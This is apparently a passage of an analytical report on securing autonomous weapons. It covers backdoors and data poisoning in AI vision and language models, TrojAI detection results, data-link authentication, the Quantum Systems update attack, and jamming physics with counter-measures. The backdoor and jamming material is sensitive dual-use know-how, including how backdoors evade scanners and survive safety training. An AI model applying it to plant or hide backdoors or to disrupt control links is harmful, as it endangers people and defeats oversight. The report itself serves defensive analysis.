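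For a weapon, it may not matter much whether an attacker must corrupt a fixed number of training images or a fixed percentage of them. If an army has 20,000 labelled pictures of vehicles, 1 per cent is 200, so a single employee of a labelling contractor could handle enough images in either case.

### What TrojAI found

IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, began the TrojAI programme in 2020, and the final report came out in January 2026. Evaluators gave research teams collections of models, some clean and some backdoored, and the teams wrote programs to tell them apart. The most successful approach was trigger inversion, in which the program searches for a small pattern that pushes many different images towards one label. If an unusually small pattern does this reliably, the model is suspect.

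The teams reported a score called AUC. It is the probability that the program rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Reese and colleagues give these results for trigger inversion:

| Type of model | Date of test | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | 2020 to early 2021, four rounds | 0.91 to 0.93 |
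| Image classifiers | September 2022 | 0.86 |
| Object detectors | 2022 and 2023 | 0.96 and 0.93 |
| Detectors of malicious network traffic | 2024 | 0.71 |
| Language models | 2024 | 1.00 |

Object detectors find and label things within a wider scene, so they are probably the models closest to what a weapon needs. Earlier scanners took about 50 hours to check each detector for backdoors, while the evaluators allowed ten minutes. A scanner called ODSCAN cut the time to a few hundred seconds.

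The scores are impressive but can mislead a buyer. In the collections used to develop and test these tools, about half the models were often backdoored, and the real proportion is presumably far lower. Suppose a scanner catches 90 per cent of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of clean ones, and one model in 1,000 has a backdoor. The probability that a flagged model really has one is

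0.9 × 0.001 / (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.999) ≈ 0.009

or less than 1 per cent. False alarms were a persistent problem in TrojAI, partly because clean models develop weaknesses of their own. A model that has mostly seen cows on grass may treat grass as evidence of a cow, and a scanner can mistake this shortcut for a planted trigger.

Backdoors with less reliable triggers can also escape detection, and they may be good enough for an enemy who can paint the trigger on every tank. Four teams' detection programs had perfect scores on the 2024 language models. When evaluators tried the same programs on 12 models with less reliable triggers, the results varied widely and the worst was close to guessing. In an earlier question-answering round, though, the typical score fell by less than 0.05.

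### SABER and the missing battlefield evidence

TrojAI tested models on computers. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started a separate programme, SABER, to attack whole military systems that use AI. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) describes a 24-month effort in which a red team, a group that plays the enemy, repeatedly attacks autonomous ground and air vehicles in realistic exercises. Proposals were due in May 2025, so the work should run until at least mid-2027.

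DARPA's descriptions of SABER cover its aims and rules but give no detection rates or attack results. The programme's web page, *SABER*, states that attacks on AI "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings" and that the risks to battlefield systems remain "largely unknown".

Neither DARPA nor Reese and colleagues report a confirmed backdoor in a fielded weapon. The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that none exists, because a planted error, like the effect of a hardware Trojan, can pass for an ordinary fault unless the same mark keeps turning up. As Liu and colleagues caution, the large number of papers on backdoors reflects researchers' attention, not how often attacks happen.

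### Which counter-measures are worth their cost

Controlled data collection is meant to keep poisoned images out of the training data. The developer takes its own photographs, records who labelled each one, and has other people relabel a sample. This should catch the yellow squares. It may not catch clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker alters the pixels imperceptibly, so every picture looks normal and has the right label. The larger drawback is reduced variety. An army can't photograph enemy vehicles whenever it likes, and a model trained on a small, controlled collection may fail in weather or terrain that the collection doesn't include. Reese and colleagues consider it impractical for any single organisation to fully vet public datasets and outside models.

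A developer can use a secret key to add a digital signature to each dataset and model, and any later change to the file makes the signature invalid. A weapon that checks the signature before loading a model will reject one that somebody swapped or edited after signing. But a model poisoned before signing will still have a valid signature. The signature also doesn't protect the software that runs the model, and DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) accepts tampering with that software as a valid form of attack. Armies should still sign their models, because signing takes comparatively little work, mostly protecting the keys and signing again after every update.

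Trigger search is the best available way to check a model from outside, because it doesn't require access to the training data or trust in the supplier. It works best on small, consistent triggers and can miss complex ones. Because it also produces false alarms, a positive result should lead to closer examination rather than automatic rejection.

Retraining on trusted data weakens many backdoors but may not remove them. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data slowly weakened one of their backdoors, at a rate that depended on how they had planted it. Selective amnesia, a more drastic method, scrambles the model by training it on random labels, then reteaches it the real task from a small clean dataset. In some language-model experiments that Reese and colleagues describe, safety training failed to remove the backdoor, and training against hostile inputs sometimes taught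 the model to recognise the backdoor's trigger more precisely.

Repairing a model can also make it less accurate. In a 2024 TrojAI test of image classifiers, simple pruning, which removes some of the weights, left triggers working 24 per cent of the time and cut accuracy to 71 per cent in backdoored models and 51 per cent in clean ones. A program that compared the network's internal activity with its activity on 300 reference images, and corrected the difference, left triggers working 7 per cent of the time, with accuracy at 96 per cent in backdoored models and 98 per cent in clean ones. Its developers had trained it on 288 street-sign classifiers, half of them backdoored, and a weapons maker would be unlikely to have a comparable collection of military models.

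A second model from an unrelated supplier can catch a backdoor that every other check has missed, because the two suppliers are unlikely to have planted the same trigger. As with Nyagudi's autopilot modules, this fails if the two models share a flaw, for example because both suppliers started from the same pre-trained model or public dataset. The second model also needs computing power and electricity, which are scarce in a small drone, and the two models will disagree on some ordinary images. If each is wrong on 5 per cent of these images and their errors are independent, at least one will be wrong on nearly 10 per cent.

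The weapon also needs a rule for when the two models disagree. If it fires only when both detect a target, an attacker must corrupt both to cause a wrongful strike, but can stop it from firing on a tank by corrupting either one.

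## Can malicious code or false commands enter over a data link?

Someone attacking the data link may need only a transmitter, and can use it while the weapon is in the air, whereas a saboteur in the supply chain has to reach a chip, a camera or a set of training images. The link may also be a connection to a ground computer instead of a radio. This computer often loads the mission before launch, and it gets its own software updates from the manufacturer over a network.

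An adversary who reaches a link can listen to it, replay old messages, issue false commands or deliver malicious code.

Listening to a data link requires a receiver within range, knowledge of the signal's format, and the key if the signal is encrypted. The listener transmits nothing, so the link's owner may never find out.

An attacker can replay a message by recording a genuine one and sending it again later, even without being able to read it. If an encrypted transmission made a drone turn for home yesterday, the same transmission may make it turn for home today, unless the drone can tell old messages from new ones.

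Sending a false command requires more knowledge, because the attacker has to write a message that the weapon can process. The weapon must also accept commands without authentication, or the attacker must have its key. Even then, the attacker can use only the commands that the designers built in. For example, nobody can order a munition to change its target list in flight if it has no command for that.

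Malicious code could remove that limit, but only if the weapon's processor runs it. Software normally treats incoming bits as data, such as a speed or a waypoint. If someone sends a program in place of a waypoint, the navigation software gets absurd coordinates and should reject them. To make the processor run the program, the attacker needs either a flaw in the software that handles messages or access to a trusted update route. For example, a programmer may set aside memory for 100 characters and forget to check the length, so that a longer message spills into the memory that determines which instructions run next. An update route exists to accept and install new code, so an attacker who can use it doesn't need a flaw.

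### The Predator videos

The best-known case of eavesdropping on a drone's data link is from Iraq. In December 2009 the Wall Street Journal reported that militants had recorded live video from American Predator drones with SkyGrabber, a Russian program that cost about $26 and was normally used to save films and other files from satellite broadcasts. American forces had found the footage on captured laptops. The drones sent the video unencrypted. According to the Journal, the Pentagon had known about this weakness since the 1990s but had assumed that local adversaries wouldn't know how to exploit it.

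The newspaper reported no evidence that the militants had taken control of a drone or interfered with its flight. Receiving a video signal doesn't let anyone send commands. The militants could still have learned which places the Americans were watching.

The repair was slow. Wired reported in 2012 that only 30 to 50 per cent of Predators and the larger Reapers had fully encrypted transmissions. Encryption also meant that every soldier who needed to watch the video had to have a compatible receiver and the right key. An autonomous weapon may send less video than a Predator, but if it sends its controllers a picture before an attack, an eavesdropper could find out what it is about to hit.

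### How message authentication works

Encryption hides a message but doesn't prove who sent it. With some ciphers, an attacker who flips one bit of the scrambled message flips the same bit of the readable one, without knowing the key. A checksum, the short number that many radio protocols add to catch transmission errors, doesn't help against an attacker either, because anyone can calculate it. Message authentication uses a secret in the calculation:

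t = MAC(K, c, m)

where K is the secret key, c a message counter, m the message and t a short code called a tag. The steps are:

1. Before launch, a technician loads the same key K into the control station and the weapon.
2. The station gives every message the next number. "Return to base" might be number 418.
3. The station calculates the tag from the key, the number and the message.
4. It transmits the number, the message and the tag, but never the key.
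5. The weapon calculates the tag itself, using its own copy of the key. If the result differs from the tag it received, it discards the message.
6. If the tags match, the weapon checks that 418 is higher than the last number it accepted. If so, it stores 418 and obeys.

An attacker who changes the message fails at step 5, because changing even one bit produces an unpredictably different tag. An attacker who replays message 418 fails at step 6. Relabelling it as 419 doesn't help, because the tag was calculated using the original number. Lost messages don't cause trouble, because the next number only has to be higher than the last one accepted.

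Counters also have weaknesses. A weapon that doesn't save the last number it received will accept old messages again after a restart. An attacker could also block message 418 and deliver it ten minutes later, and the weapon would accept it if nothing newer had arrived. Adding the time to each message solves this, but the weapon then needs a reliable clock.

Without the key, an attacker could try to guess the tag. A 48-bit tag has 2⁴⁸ possible values, about 281 trillion. If each guess is random and independent, an attacker needs 2⁴⁸ guesses on average. At 100 guesses a second, this takes

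2⁴⁸ / 100 ≈ 2.8 × 10¹² seconds ≈ 89,000 years

During a two-hour flight, the attacker could make 720,000 guesses, with about a one in 390 million chance that any of them would succeed. On a faster link that allowed a million guesses a second, the average time to a correct guess would fall to about nine years, still far longer than any flight. The weapon could also stop accepting messages after a run of bad tags, but then an attacker could send bad tags to cut it off from its owner.

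An attacker who has recorded one genuine message and its tag can try to guess the key on their own computer, testing possible keys as fast as the computer allows. This has practically no chance of finding a random 256-bit key, but it may work if the key was made from a short password.

Even perfect authentication doesn't keep the link open, because jamming can drown out genuine messages along with false ones.

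### MAVLink

MAVLink is an open message format that many civilian drones and some military ones use to exchange commands, positions and status reports. Its first version has no message authentication, and its second offers it as an option called signing. According to the developers' documentation, signing adds 13 bytes to each message: one to identify the link, six for the time and six for the authentication tag. The tag is therefore 48 bits long, so the figure of 89,000 years applies to guessing it at random.

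The timestamp serves as the counter, so a receiver rejects any message whose timestamp is not newer than the last one from the same sender on the same link. Messages take up slightly more radio capacity, but the increase is noticeable for short messages such as a heartbeat, which grows from 21 bytes to 34.

The main weakness is that signing is optional. A drone that also accepts unsigned commands gains nothing from signing, because an attacker can leave out the tag. Neither version encrypts messages, so anyone who picks up the signal can read the drone's position. The public vulnerability record CVE-2020-10282 lists the first version's lack of authentication as a flaw. According to the record, the second version relies on a key shared by all devices in a network, so one compromised device makes the whole scheme unreliable. The message that sets a new key contains the key, so the documentation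 advises users to send it only over a secure connection, such as a cable.

This makes MAVLink a poor guide to expensive military links with their own encryption. It's more relevant to cheap weapons built from commercial autopilots, whose security may depend on whether someone turned on message signing and kept the key safe.

An attacker who steals the key no longer has to guess the authentication tag, because the key produces the right one at the first attempt. The weapon cannot distinguish the thief from its owner, because the tag only shows that the sender had the key.

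### The attack on Quantum Systems

The most important recent case involved a software update. The German company Quantum Systems makes the Vector, a reconnaissance drone that Ukraine uses and that the German armed forces call the Falke. The Vector is not a weapon, but the company has three joint ventures in Ukraine that make small attack drones, interceptors and ground vehicles, according to Antena 3's *Startup-ul de 7 miliarde de euro care produce drone pentru Ucraina*. Operators use a ground program called QBase to plan missions, monitor flights and process the results.

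In late October 2026 the company detected a security incident, which it called "an active cyberattack by hostile actors" after investigating. Most of the details come from the Financial Times and Der Spiegel, which relied partly on unnamed sources. Intruders had entered the corporate network and placed malicious code, disguised as a QBase update, on the server that distributes updates to customers. The server then sent the code out. RMF24's *Flota niemieckiej armii była uziemiona. Cyberatak na producenta dronów* reports that it went to servers belonging to the Bundeswehr and other customers, not directly to any drone.

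The update was discovered because nobody had scheduled it. RMF24 reports that inspectors at the receiving end noticed this, while TecnoAndroid's *Quantum Systems, attacco hacker ai droni tedeschi tramite QBase* reports that the alarm was raised inside the company. Both may be true, if a customer's question prompted the company to look. TechRadar's *Hackers try to plant malware into Ukraine-bound drones* states that security checks caught the package before it reached the aircraft. SecurityLab's *Хакеры посадили немецкие военные дроны на землю*, a Russian trade report, says only that there is no confirmation that the drones' on-board systems were infected.

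The Bundeswehr grounded its Quantum Systems drones as a precaution. The Financial Times broke the story on 12 November, and the company published a statement the same day. CNA's *Quantum Systems says grounded German military drones flying again after cyberattack* quotes a spokesperson as saying on 13 November that the fleet was operating normally again, including in Germany, and that the Bundeswehr had been the only customer to ground its drones. The Financial Times reported that the grounding had kept the company out of a recent military exercise. The German defence ministry declined to comment and referred questions to the company, according to *Quantum Systems* (Mackenzie, Wacket and Hübner, 2026), a Reuters report. The company is therefore the only source for the resumption, and the exact length of the grounding is not public.

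Nobody has officially named the attackers. Germany's military counter-intelligence service, domestic intelligence service and federal cybersecurity office have joined the investigation. Suspicion has fallen on Russia, which consistently denies being behind such incidents, according to ETV Bharat's *German Drone Maker Supplying Ukraine Reports Cyberattack* (2026). The company believes attackers chose it because of its work for Ukraine. It had signed a contract in October to supply Ukraine with interceptor drones, and in July German intelligence had warned that companies supporting Ukraine faced a high risk of Russian cyberattacks and sabotage.

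SecurityLab notes that the company's statement also doesn't explain how the intruders first got in or what the malicious program could do, and that nobody has published technical indicators that would let other users check their computers. It is unknown how many customers installed the file or whether the attackers gained lasting access to any customer's network. Antena 3 reports that it is also unclear whether the attack affected the company's operations in Ukraine. The company says its quick response and "the characteristics of the incident" leave no risk to users, but outsiders can't judge this without knowing those characteristics.

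The press disagrees about whether the attack worked. TechRadar's headline calls it a failure, while Fadda (2026), in *L'aggiornamento che non doveva arrivare*, relays the Financial Times' view that it was a rare public example of a successful attack on a Western defence supplier. The answer depends on the attackers' goal. No one has shown that they changed how any drone flew, but they got malicious code through a trusted route to military servers, and the Bundeswehr's drones missed an exercise. The Pentagon's definition of failure would cover this as a "perceived" loss of function.

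Malicious code on a planning computer could be dangerous for an autonomous weapon even if it never spread further. An operator uses that computer to set the weapon's area and targets. If the code changed those limits before the computer sent them, the message would still carry a correct tag and the weapon would obey it.

### Signed updates

A signed update uses a pair of keys instead of one shared secret. The developer keeps the private key, which makes signatures. Every weapon and ground computer has the matching public key, which can check signatures but can't make them. An update then goes through these steps:

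1. The developer finishes the software and gives it a version number.
2. A program condenses the whole file into a short fingerprint, called a hash. Changing any part of the file changes the hash.
3. The developer signs the hash with the private key.
4. A server sends out the file and the signature.
5. The receiving device calculates the hash of the file it got, and uses the public key to check that the signature matches.
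6. The device checks that the version is newer than the one it already has, and only then installs it.

The last check matters because an old version of the software still has a valid signature. Without the check, an attacker could reinstall a version with a known flaw and exploit it.

A captured weapon is less of a problem for signed updates than for message authentication, because an enemy can't sign an update with the public key extracted from it. The private key does need protection, and whether a compromised update server defeats the check depends largely on where that key is stored.

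If the server only stores files signed on another computer, an intruder can replace a file but can't give the replacement a valid signature, so devices that check signatures will reject it. The intruder could still hold back genuine updates, leaving customers with flaws they believe are fixed.

If the manufacturer's update server also signs the files, an intruder who breaks into it can have a malicious update signed like any other. The update will also carry a valid signature if the intruder alters the software before the developer signs it, as in the SolarWinds attack. Checking that the connection is to the manufacturer's real server doesn't stop either attack, because the malicious update comes from that server.

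Press accounts of the Quantum Systems attack don't mention whether the false update carried a valid signature. If it did, the attackers had reached the signing key or the signing process. If it didn't, either the customers' servers weren't checking signatures or they had stored the file but not yet tried to install it. Each possibility would call for a different repair.

Other attackers have used the same route. In 2017 a supposed update to Ukrainian accounting software infected computers in at least 65 countries, and investigators blamed Russian military intelligence, according to RMF24. In July 2026 CubePilot, an Australian maker of drone hardware and embedded software that supports Ukraine, suffered what TecnoAndroid describes as DNS hijacking. DNS turns a website's name into a numerical address, so a hijacker can send visitors to a different server. Hollingworth's *CubePilot boss confirms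 defence systems taken offline after ‘security incident’* reports that the chief executive confirmed a "security incident" and warned customers that some systems were offline. Such a hijack could deliver malicious updates, but TecnoAndroid notes that nobody has confirmed that this one did. Signature checks would help, since controlling DNS doesn't give an attacker the private key used to sign updates.

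### Keys in captured weapons

An enemy can take apart weapons that crash, run out of power or fail to explode. If a whole fleet shares one message key, extracting it from one weapon lets the enemy command every weapon still using it.

If each weapon has its own key, a stolen key exposes only that weapon. But the control station then has to store and manage all the keys, and a theft from the station would expose the whole fleet. Managing keys is harder in a swarm because the drones also communicate with one another. If every pair of drones has a separate key, n drones need n(n − 1)/2 keys, or 4,950 for a swarm of 100. A single group key is far simpler, but the capture of one drone then exposes the whole group.

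Short-lived keys are probably the best compromise for munitions. A crew loads a key just before launch, the weapon keeps it in memory that is erased when the power fails, and the station stops using it after the mission. An enemy who recovers the wreck the next day should not find a usable key. This method makes more work for crews near the front, who need loading equipment and may load the wrong key under pressure, leaving the weapon unable to accept its owner's commands. Chips that erase their keys when someone opens the casing offer extra protection, but a hard landing could also trigger the erasure.

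The owner can also cancel a key after a capture, if somebody notices the loss. A weapon that is out of contact won't receive the cancellation, so it may keep accepting the stolen key until it lands or the key expires.

### Keeping the radio away from the controls

Authentication doesn't remove flaws in the software that receives messages. Some of this software has to handle a message before it can check the tag, so even an attacker without a key might be able to exploit a flaw there.

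Designers can limit the damage by running communications and flight control on separate computers, or in strictly separated parts of one. The communications computer may pass on only a short list of requests in a fixed format, such as "turn to heading 090" or "abort". The flight computer checks each request against limits that the operator set before launch and rejects, for example, any that would take the weapon outside the permitted area. Malicious code that takes over the radio software could then send only the requests on this list.

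A second computer adds weight, cost and power consumption, which matter more in a small munition than in a large aircraft. The separation also makes the system less flexible, because each new kind of command requires changing and retesting the connection between the two sides, which may tempt engineers to add shortcuts. The separation can't stop a false command of a permitted kind, and it doesn't protect the flight computer if that computer accepts a malicious update. Removing the data link altogether would give more protection, but the owner could then no longer call off an attack.

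### Staged updates and the way back

Before distributing an update, an army can hold the file on its own server, ask the manufacturer through a separate channel whether it is genuine, and compare its hash with that of the manufacturer's copy. These checks take little effort and would probably catch a false update like the one in October. If an attacker replaced the file in a scheduled release, the timing would be less suspicious, but comparing hashes would still reveal the change unless the attacker had also altered the manufacturer's reference copy.

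The army can then install the update on a few drones and watch them before updating the rest. If it tries the update on ten of its 1,000 drones and they crash, it loses only those ten. But malicious code that stays dormant until a certain date will pass the trial and reach all 1,000, much as a hardware Trojan passes a factory test. Waiting is also risky, since most updates are genuine and some fix vulnerabilities that an enemy is already exploiting.

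Rollback means returning to the previous version when an update goes wrong. The device needs enough memory for both versions, and updates must not be able to change the part that switches between them, or malicious code could disable it. Rollback also conflicts with the rule that a device should accept only newer versions. One solution is a signed minimum version. The device may return to any version no older than the minimum, which the developer raises whenever someone finds a serious flaw. If the developer raises it too soon and the new version is faulty, the fleet may have no usable version until the next update arrives.

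## What happens when the control link is jammed?

An enemy without the key can't forge commands but can still block genuine ones by jamming the link. Jamming only takes a transmitter that puts enough power on the right frequency at the receiver, so it works even if the software has no flaws and the enemy doesn't know what the messages say. To block commands, a jammer has to overpower the operator's signal at the weapon's receiver. Video and status reports go to a receiver beside the operator, which may be too far from a jammer near the weapon to be disturbed. The operator may still see the weapon's video but be unable to steer it, or be able to steer it without seeing the video.

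### The ratio of jammer to signal

In free space a radio signal spreads out as it travels, and the power that reaches a receiver falls with the square of the distance. Dividing the jammer's power at the receiver, J, by the operator's, S, gives

J/S = (P_J G_J / P_S G_S) × (d_S / d_J)²

where P is the power of each transmitter, G the gain of its antenna (how strongly it concentrates power towards the receiver) and d its distance from the receiver. The formula assumes that the weapon's own antenna picks up both signals equally well and that all the jammer's power falls within the receiver's channel.

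If the operator is 10 km from the weapon, the jammer is 2 km from it, and their transmitters and antennas are identical, the jammer's signal arrives (10/2)² = 25 times stronger. To match it by power alone, the operator would need a transmitter 25 times as powerful. Engineers usually express such ratios in decibels (10 times the base-10 logarithm), so this one is about 14 dB.

The ratio gets worse during an attack, because the weapon flies away from its operator and often towards the jammer. If the jammer sits on a tank 10 km from the operator, the two signals are equally strong when the drone is halfway there. When the drone is 1 km from the tank, the jammer's signal is 81 times stronger than the operator's, and at 100 metres it is about 9,800 times stronger (40 dB).

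Near the ground, a signal's power falls faster with distance than in free space because the reflection from the earth partly cancels the direct signal. *Jamming Efficacy of Communications Links* (Warrington, 2022) uses a formula for low antennas in which power falls with the fourth power of distance. By that formula, the signal from the jammer 2 km away would be 625 times (28 dB) stronger than the operator's. A drone flying high is closer to the free-space case, but it has to descend to hit a target, and hills or trees may then block the operator's signal completely.

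Warrington advises jamming crews to pay as much attention to the distance between the two radios as to their jammer's power. In his example, the jammer is 4 km from the receiving radio, and the transmitting radio has to come within about 2.5 km of the receiver to match the jammer's signal there. Moving the jammer 1 km closer to the receiver shrinks that distance to 1.9 km. A crew that ignores the distance between the radios may report a link as broken after the radios have moved closer together and restored it.

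### Processing gain

The operator can also make the signal easier to pick out. One method replaces each bit with a sequence of, say, 100 short pulses in a pattern that only the two radios know. The receiver multiplies the incoming signal by the same pattern and adds up the results. The operator's pulses reinforce one another, while the jammer's signal mostly cancels out because it doesn't match the pattern. This increases the power of the operator's signal relative to the jammer's by a factor of 100, a processing gain of 20 dB.

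In the first example, 20 dB of gain turns the jammer's 14 dB lead into a 6 dB advantage for the operator, whose signal is now effectively four times as strong as the jammer's. A receiver that needs a 10 dB advantage would still lose the link. The jammer could also cancel the operator's advantage by quadrupling its power or halving its distance to 1 km. Against the jammer on the tank, the same gain keeps the operator's signal stronger until the drone is about 900 metres from the target.

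Processing gain uses up radio bandwidth. It is roughly the bandwidth of the spread signal divided by the data rate:

G_p = B / R

In a 10 MHz channel, commands at 100,000 bits a second get a gain of 100, while video at 5 million bits a second gets a gain of only 2, or 3 dB. A drone whose pilot steers by video is therefore much harder to protect than an autonomous weapon that only needs to receive an occasional abort order. If that order can arrive at 100 bits a second, the gain is 100,000, or 50 dB. The pattern also has to stay secret, because a jammer that copied it would get the same gain.

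### What the drone does next

A drone that stops receiving commands normally follows an instruction set before take-off. It may hover, return to its launch point or land, depending on the autopilot's configuration, according to *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026). *Towards a New Paradigm of UAV Safety* (2018) points out that an attacker can cut a drone's communications to trigger this response. An attacker who knows the setting can then influence where the drone goes without sending it a valid command.

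Returning to the launch point can save the drone, but it may lead enemy observers to the crew. A drone that always flies straight back at the same height is also easy to ambush. Drones typically rely on satellite navigation to return, so false position signals could divert them. A returning loitering munition also brings back its warhead, which may endanger its own side.

Hovering or circling gives the link time to recover, but the drone may be waiting inside the jammed area. The jamming crew can keep transmitting until the drone's battery runs out, or someone can shoot the drone while it waits. Landing is safer for people underneath, but landing on enemy ground gives the enemy the hardware, the software and any cryptographic keys still in memory.

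Jamming is least useful to the enemy when the weapon continues its mission. *UAV Traffic Management* (2022) notes that an autonomous drone can carry on through a temporary loss of its command and video links, but its owner can then no longer call off the attack. The enemy's jamming may even block an order that would have stopped the weapon. If a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle loses communications, the Department of Defense's 2023 directive allows it to engage only targets that an operator has already selected.

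Brief jamming can also have a lasting effect. The *DECISIVE Benchmarking Data Report* (2023) describes a test in which an evaluator transmits interference while a small drone is on the ground, hovering or carrying out commands. One possible outcome is that the drone can't reconnect after the interference stops until somebody restarts it, which is difficult if it is over enemy territory.

Designers can make these responses harder to exploit, for example by programming the drone to fly to a different recovery point each time or to leave the jammed area before it circles. The drone's crew then needs to know which response to expect, and commanders have to keep more airspace clear.

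### How many drones does Ukraine lose to jamming?

The best-known early estimate of Ukraine's drone losses, about 10,000 a month, comes from a May 2023 report by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British think tank. According to UAS Vision, the figure came from three unnamed Ukrainian officers interviewed in April and May, and the report didn't specify the types of drone. Task & Purpose's *Ukraine is losing 10,000 drones per month* attributes the losses to electronic warfare and other counter-drone weapons together, so the figure includes more than jammed drones. The RUSI report also estimated that Russia had roughly one major jamming system for every 10 km of front.

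It is also out of date. *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, Molloy's study for the Australian Army's research centre, reports that Ukraine used an average of more than 200,000 drones a month in 2025. The mix has also shifted from reconnaissance quadcopters to mostly first-person-view drones that are meant to be destroyed on impact.

For first-person-view drones, a failure rate is more informative than a monthly loss figure. RUSI's *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War*, published in February 2025 and covering 2024, estimates that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukrainian first-person-view drones failed to reach their targets. This includes failures from causes other than jamming, such as pilot error. *Drone Wars*, a February 2026 newsletter by the British politician Tugendhat, similarly reports that only about 30 per cent of Ukrainian drones get through, and attributes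 this to Russian jamming. The newsletter is a secondary source and could be repeating RUSI's estimate, so the agreement may not mean much.

Jamming probably causes a large share of the failures, but none of these figures separates it from other causes. Measuring its share would require flight records that show when each link failed and evidence of whether a jammer, a hill or a broken part was responsible, because pilots often can't tell the cause when their screens go blank.

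Interviews are better evidence of how the contest works than of how many drones are lost in it. Molloy interviewed 38 Ukrainian and Australian soldiers, officials, engineers and other specialists. In 2023 the control links of first-person-view drones mostly used two frequency bands. By 2025 they ranged from about 300 to 1,200 MHz, and jamming along the front left gaps because covering the whole range took far more equipment. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study for the French institute Ifri, reports that during 2023 jammers shrank from truck-mounted systems weighing several tons to devices of 1 to 30 kg that a soldier or vehicle could carry.

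A jammer can block the defender's own radios, and its signal gives away its position. One of Molloy's interviewees said that his side often sends one drone to find and destroy the jamming station before the others follow.

### Hopping, antennas and relays

The main counter-measures differ in what they protect against and what they cost:

| Counter-measure | What it resists | What it costs | What it leaves exposed |
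|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency hopping | Jamming on one or a few channels | Bandwidth and precise timing | Powerful jamming of the whole band; jammers that follow the hops |
| Directional antennas | Jamming from directions other than the operator's | Weight, and equipment to keep the antenna pointed | Jammers in line with the operator |
| Relays | Distance and obstacles | Another drone and crew | The relay and its own links |
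| Fibre-optic cable | All radio jamming of the control link | Payload, speed and money | The cable, the operator and the drone's body |
| On-board guidance | Loss of the link near the target | A camera, computing power and fitting to each type of drone | The earlier flight, and the ability to call off the attack |

Frequency hopping works because a jammer has limited power. The U.S. Air Force Academy's *Reading — Electromagnetic Attack* distinguishes three types of jamming: spot jamming puts all the power on one narrow band, barrage jamming spreads it over the whole frequency range, and swept jamming moves a strong signal across the range. A radio that changes channel in a secret order can leave a spot jammer transmitting on an empty channel.

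*Ultra-CAN* (2026), a paper on a receiver for drone telemetry, models a link with eight channels. A swept jammer hits one hop in eight, and a jammer that covers a quarter of the band hits a quarter of the hops. Radios can often repair these losses by sending redundant bits. A barrage jammer hits every hop, but dividing its power among eight channels weakens it by 9 dB in each. In the 10 km example, the jammer's lead would shrink from 14 dB to 5 dB. With 100 channels, the operator would be 6 dB ahead, as with the 100-pulse pattern.

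A follower jammer finds the channel a radio has just hopped to and jams it. If the radio sends 16 bursts on each channel and the jammer takes four bursts to react, it can hit the remaining 12, or 75 per cent. If the radio hops after four bursts, the jammer is always too late. Fast hopping requires the two radios to keep precise time, which is harder with cheap parts.

A directional antenna improves the signal-to-jamming ratio without using more bandwidth. If its gain is 20 dB lower toward the jammer than toward the operator, it helps as much as 20 dB of processing gain. *Agent-Based Anti-Jamming Techniques for UAV Communications in Adversarial Environments* (2025) includes multi-antenna systems, which can favour one direction and cancel interference from another. An attacking drone often has the operator behind it and the jammer ahead, which suits a directional antenna. But the drone has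 to keep track of both as it turns, and the antenna doesn't help much against a second jammer behind the drone.

A relay drone shortens the last part of the link. If it hovers 2 km from the weapon, its signal there is as strong as that of an equally powerful jammer 2 km away, while the distant operator's signal is 25 times weaker. It can also keep a line of sight over a hill. Molloy's interviewees describe separate crews for the relay, the scouting drone and the attack drone, so relaying takes more people as well as more aircraft. Kostiuk and colleagues note that relay drones are easy to detect, and one relay may serve several weapons, which makes it an attractive target.

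Buyers will struggle to compare products that use these methods. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* finds no standard benchmark for how well small drones resist jamming.

### Control through a cable

A fibre-optic drone unwinds a thin glass cable behind it, which carries commands and video as light. A radio jammer can't block the light, and the drone sends no radio signal for the enemy to detect. Ukrainian developers built such drones in 2022, but one developer told Molloy that 500 metres of cable cost $1,000. The Ukrainian radio specialist Serhiy Beskrestnov first documented Russian fibre-optic drones at the front on 7 March 2024.

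Fibre-optic drones first appeared in large numbers that August, after Ukraine's incursion into Russia's Kursk region, according to the Atlantic Council's *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine*. Ukrainian forces there relied on a single supply route, and they lost 25 per cent more vehicles than the Russians before withdrawing in March 2025. The article credits the drones with contributing to this, partly because a disproportionate share of Russian war bloggers' attack videos came from Kursk. Bloggers tend to leave out misses, so the videos show where Russia used the drones but not how often they succeeded. A Ukrainian medic's account of collapsing supplies also supports the claim that the drones contributed.

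Molloy gives a typical range of 15 to 25 km in January 2026, and later reports give 40 to 50 km and up to 65 km for some Russian drones. The Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Kanal, relaying Bloomberg in June 2026, reports that the warhead loses much of its effect beyond about 15 km, presumably because a longer cable leaves less weight for explosives. The cable can snag on trees, and in the woods of Kursk the drones had to fly so slowly that soldiers shot them down with shotguns.

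The price of cable has become a serious problem. UA.News' *Russia Has Gained an Edge Over Ukraine in Fiber-Optic Cable Procurement*, relaying the Financial Times in November 2026, reports that it rose from about $4 to nearly $30 a kilometre, so the cable for a 30 km drone can cost nearly $1,000. In June the Kyiv Independent gave an even higher price of $2,500 for a 50 km spool that used to cost $300. A whole radio-controlled drone can cost as little as $350. Fakti.bg's *Optical-fiber cables for drones have become seven times more expensive* attributes the rise to demand from data centres as well as from the war. Both armies buy mainly from China, so they face the supply problem that Wyatt described, although Ukraine depends less on cable-controlled drones than Russia does.

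A fibre-optic control link cannot be jammed, so defenders have to destroy the drone, cut the cable or reach the operator. Forsal.pl's *Ukraina wdraża wieżyczkę AI do zestrzeliwania dronów na włóknie optycznym* reported in May 2026 that more than ten Ukrainian units had a gun turret that detects and tracks drones by itself and fires when a soldier presses a button.

Kostiuk and colleagues call electronic warfare essential to an army's survival, although they write in their summary that fibre-optic drones made the electronic warfare race obsolete. The first judgement fits the evidence better, because many drones still use radio and a cable can't reach targets 100 km away. The main advantage of a cable for an autonomous weapon is that a person can watch the attack and call it off despite jamming, as long as the cable holds.

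### Guidance for the last stretch

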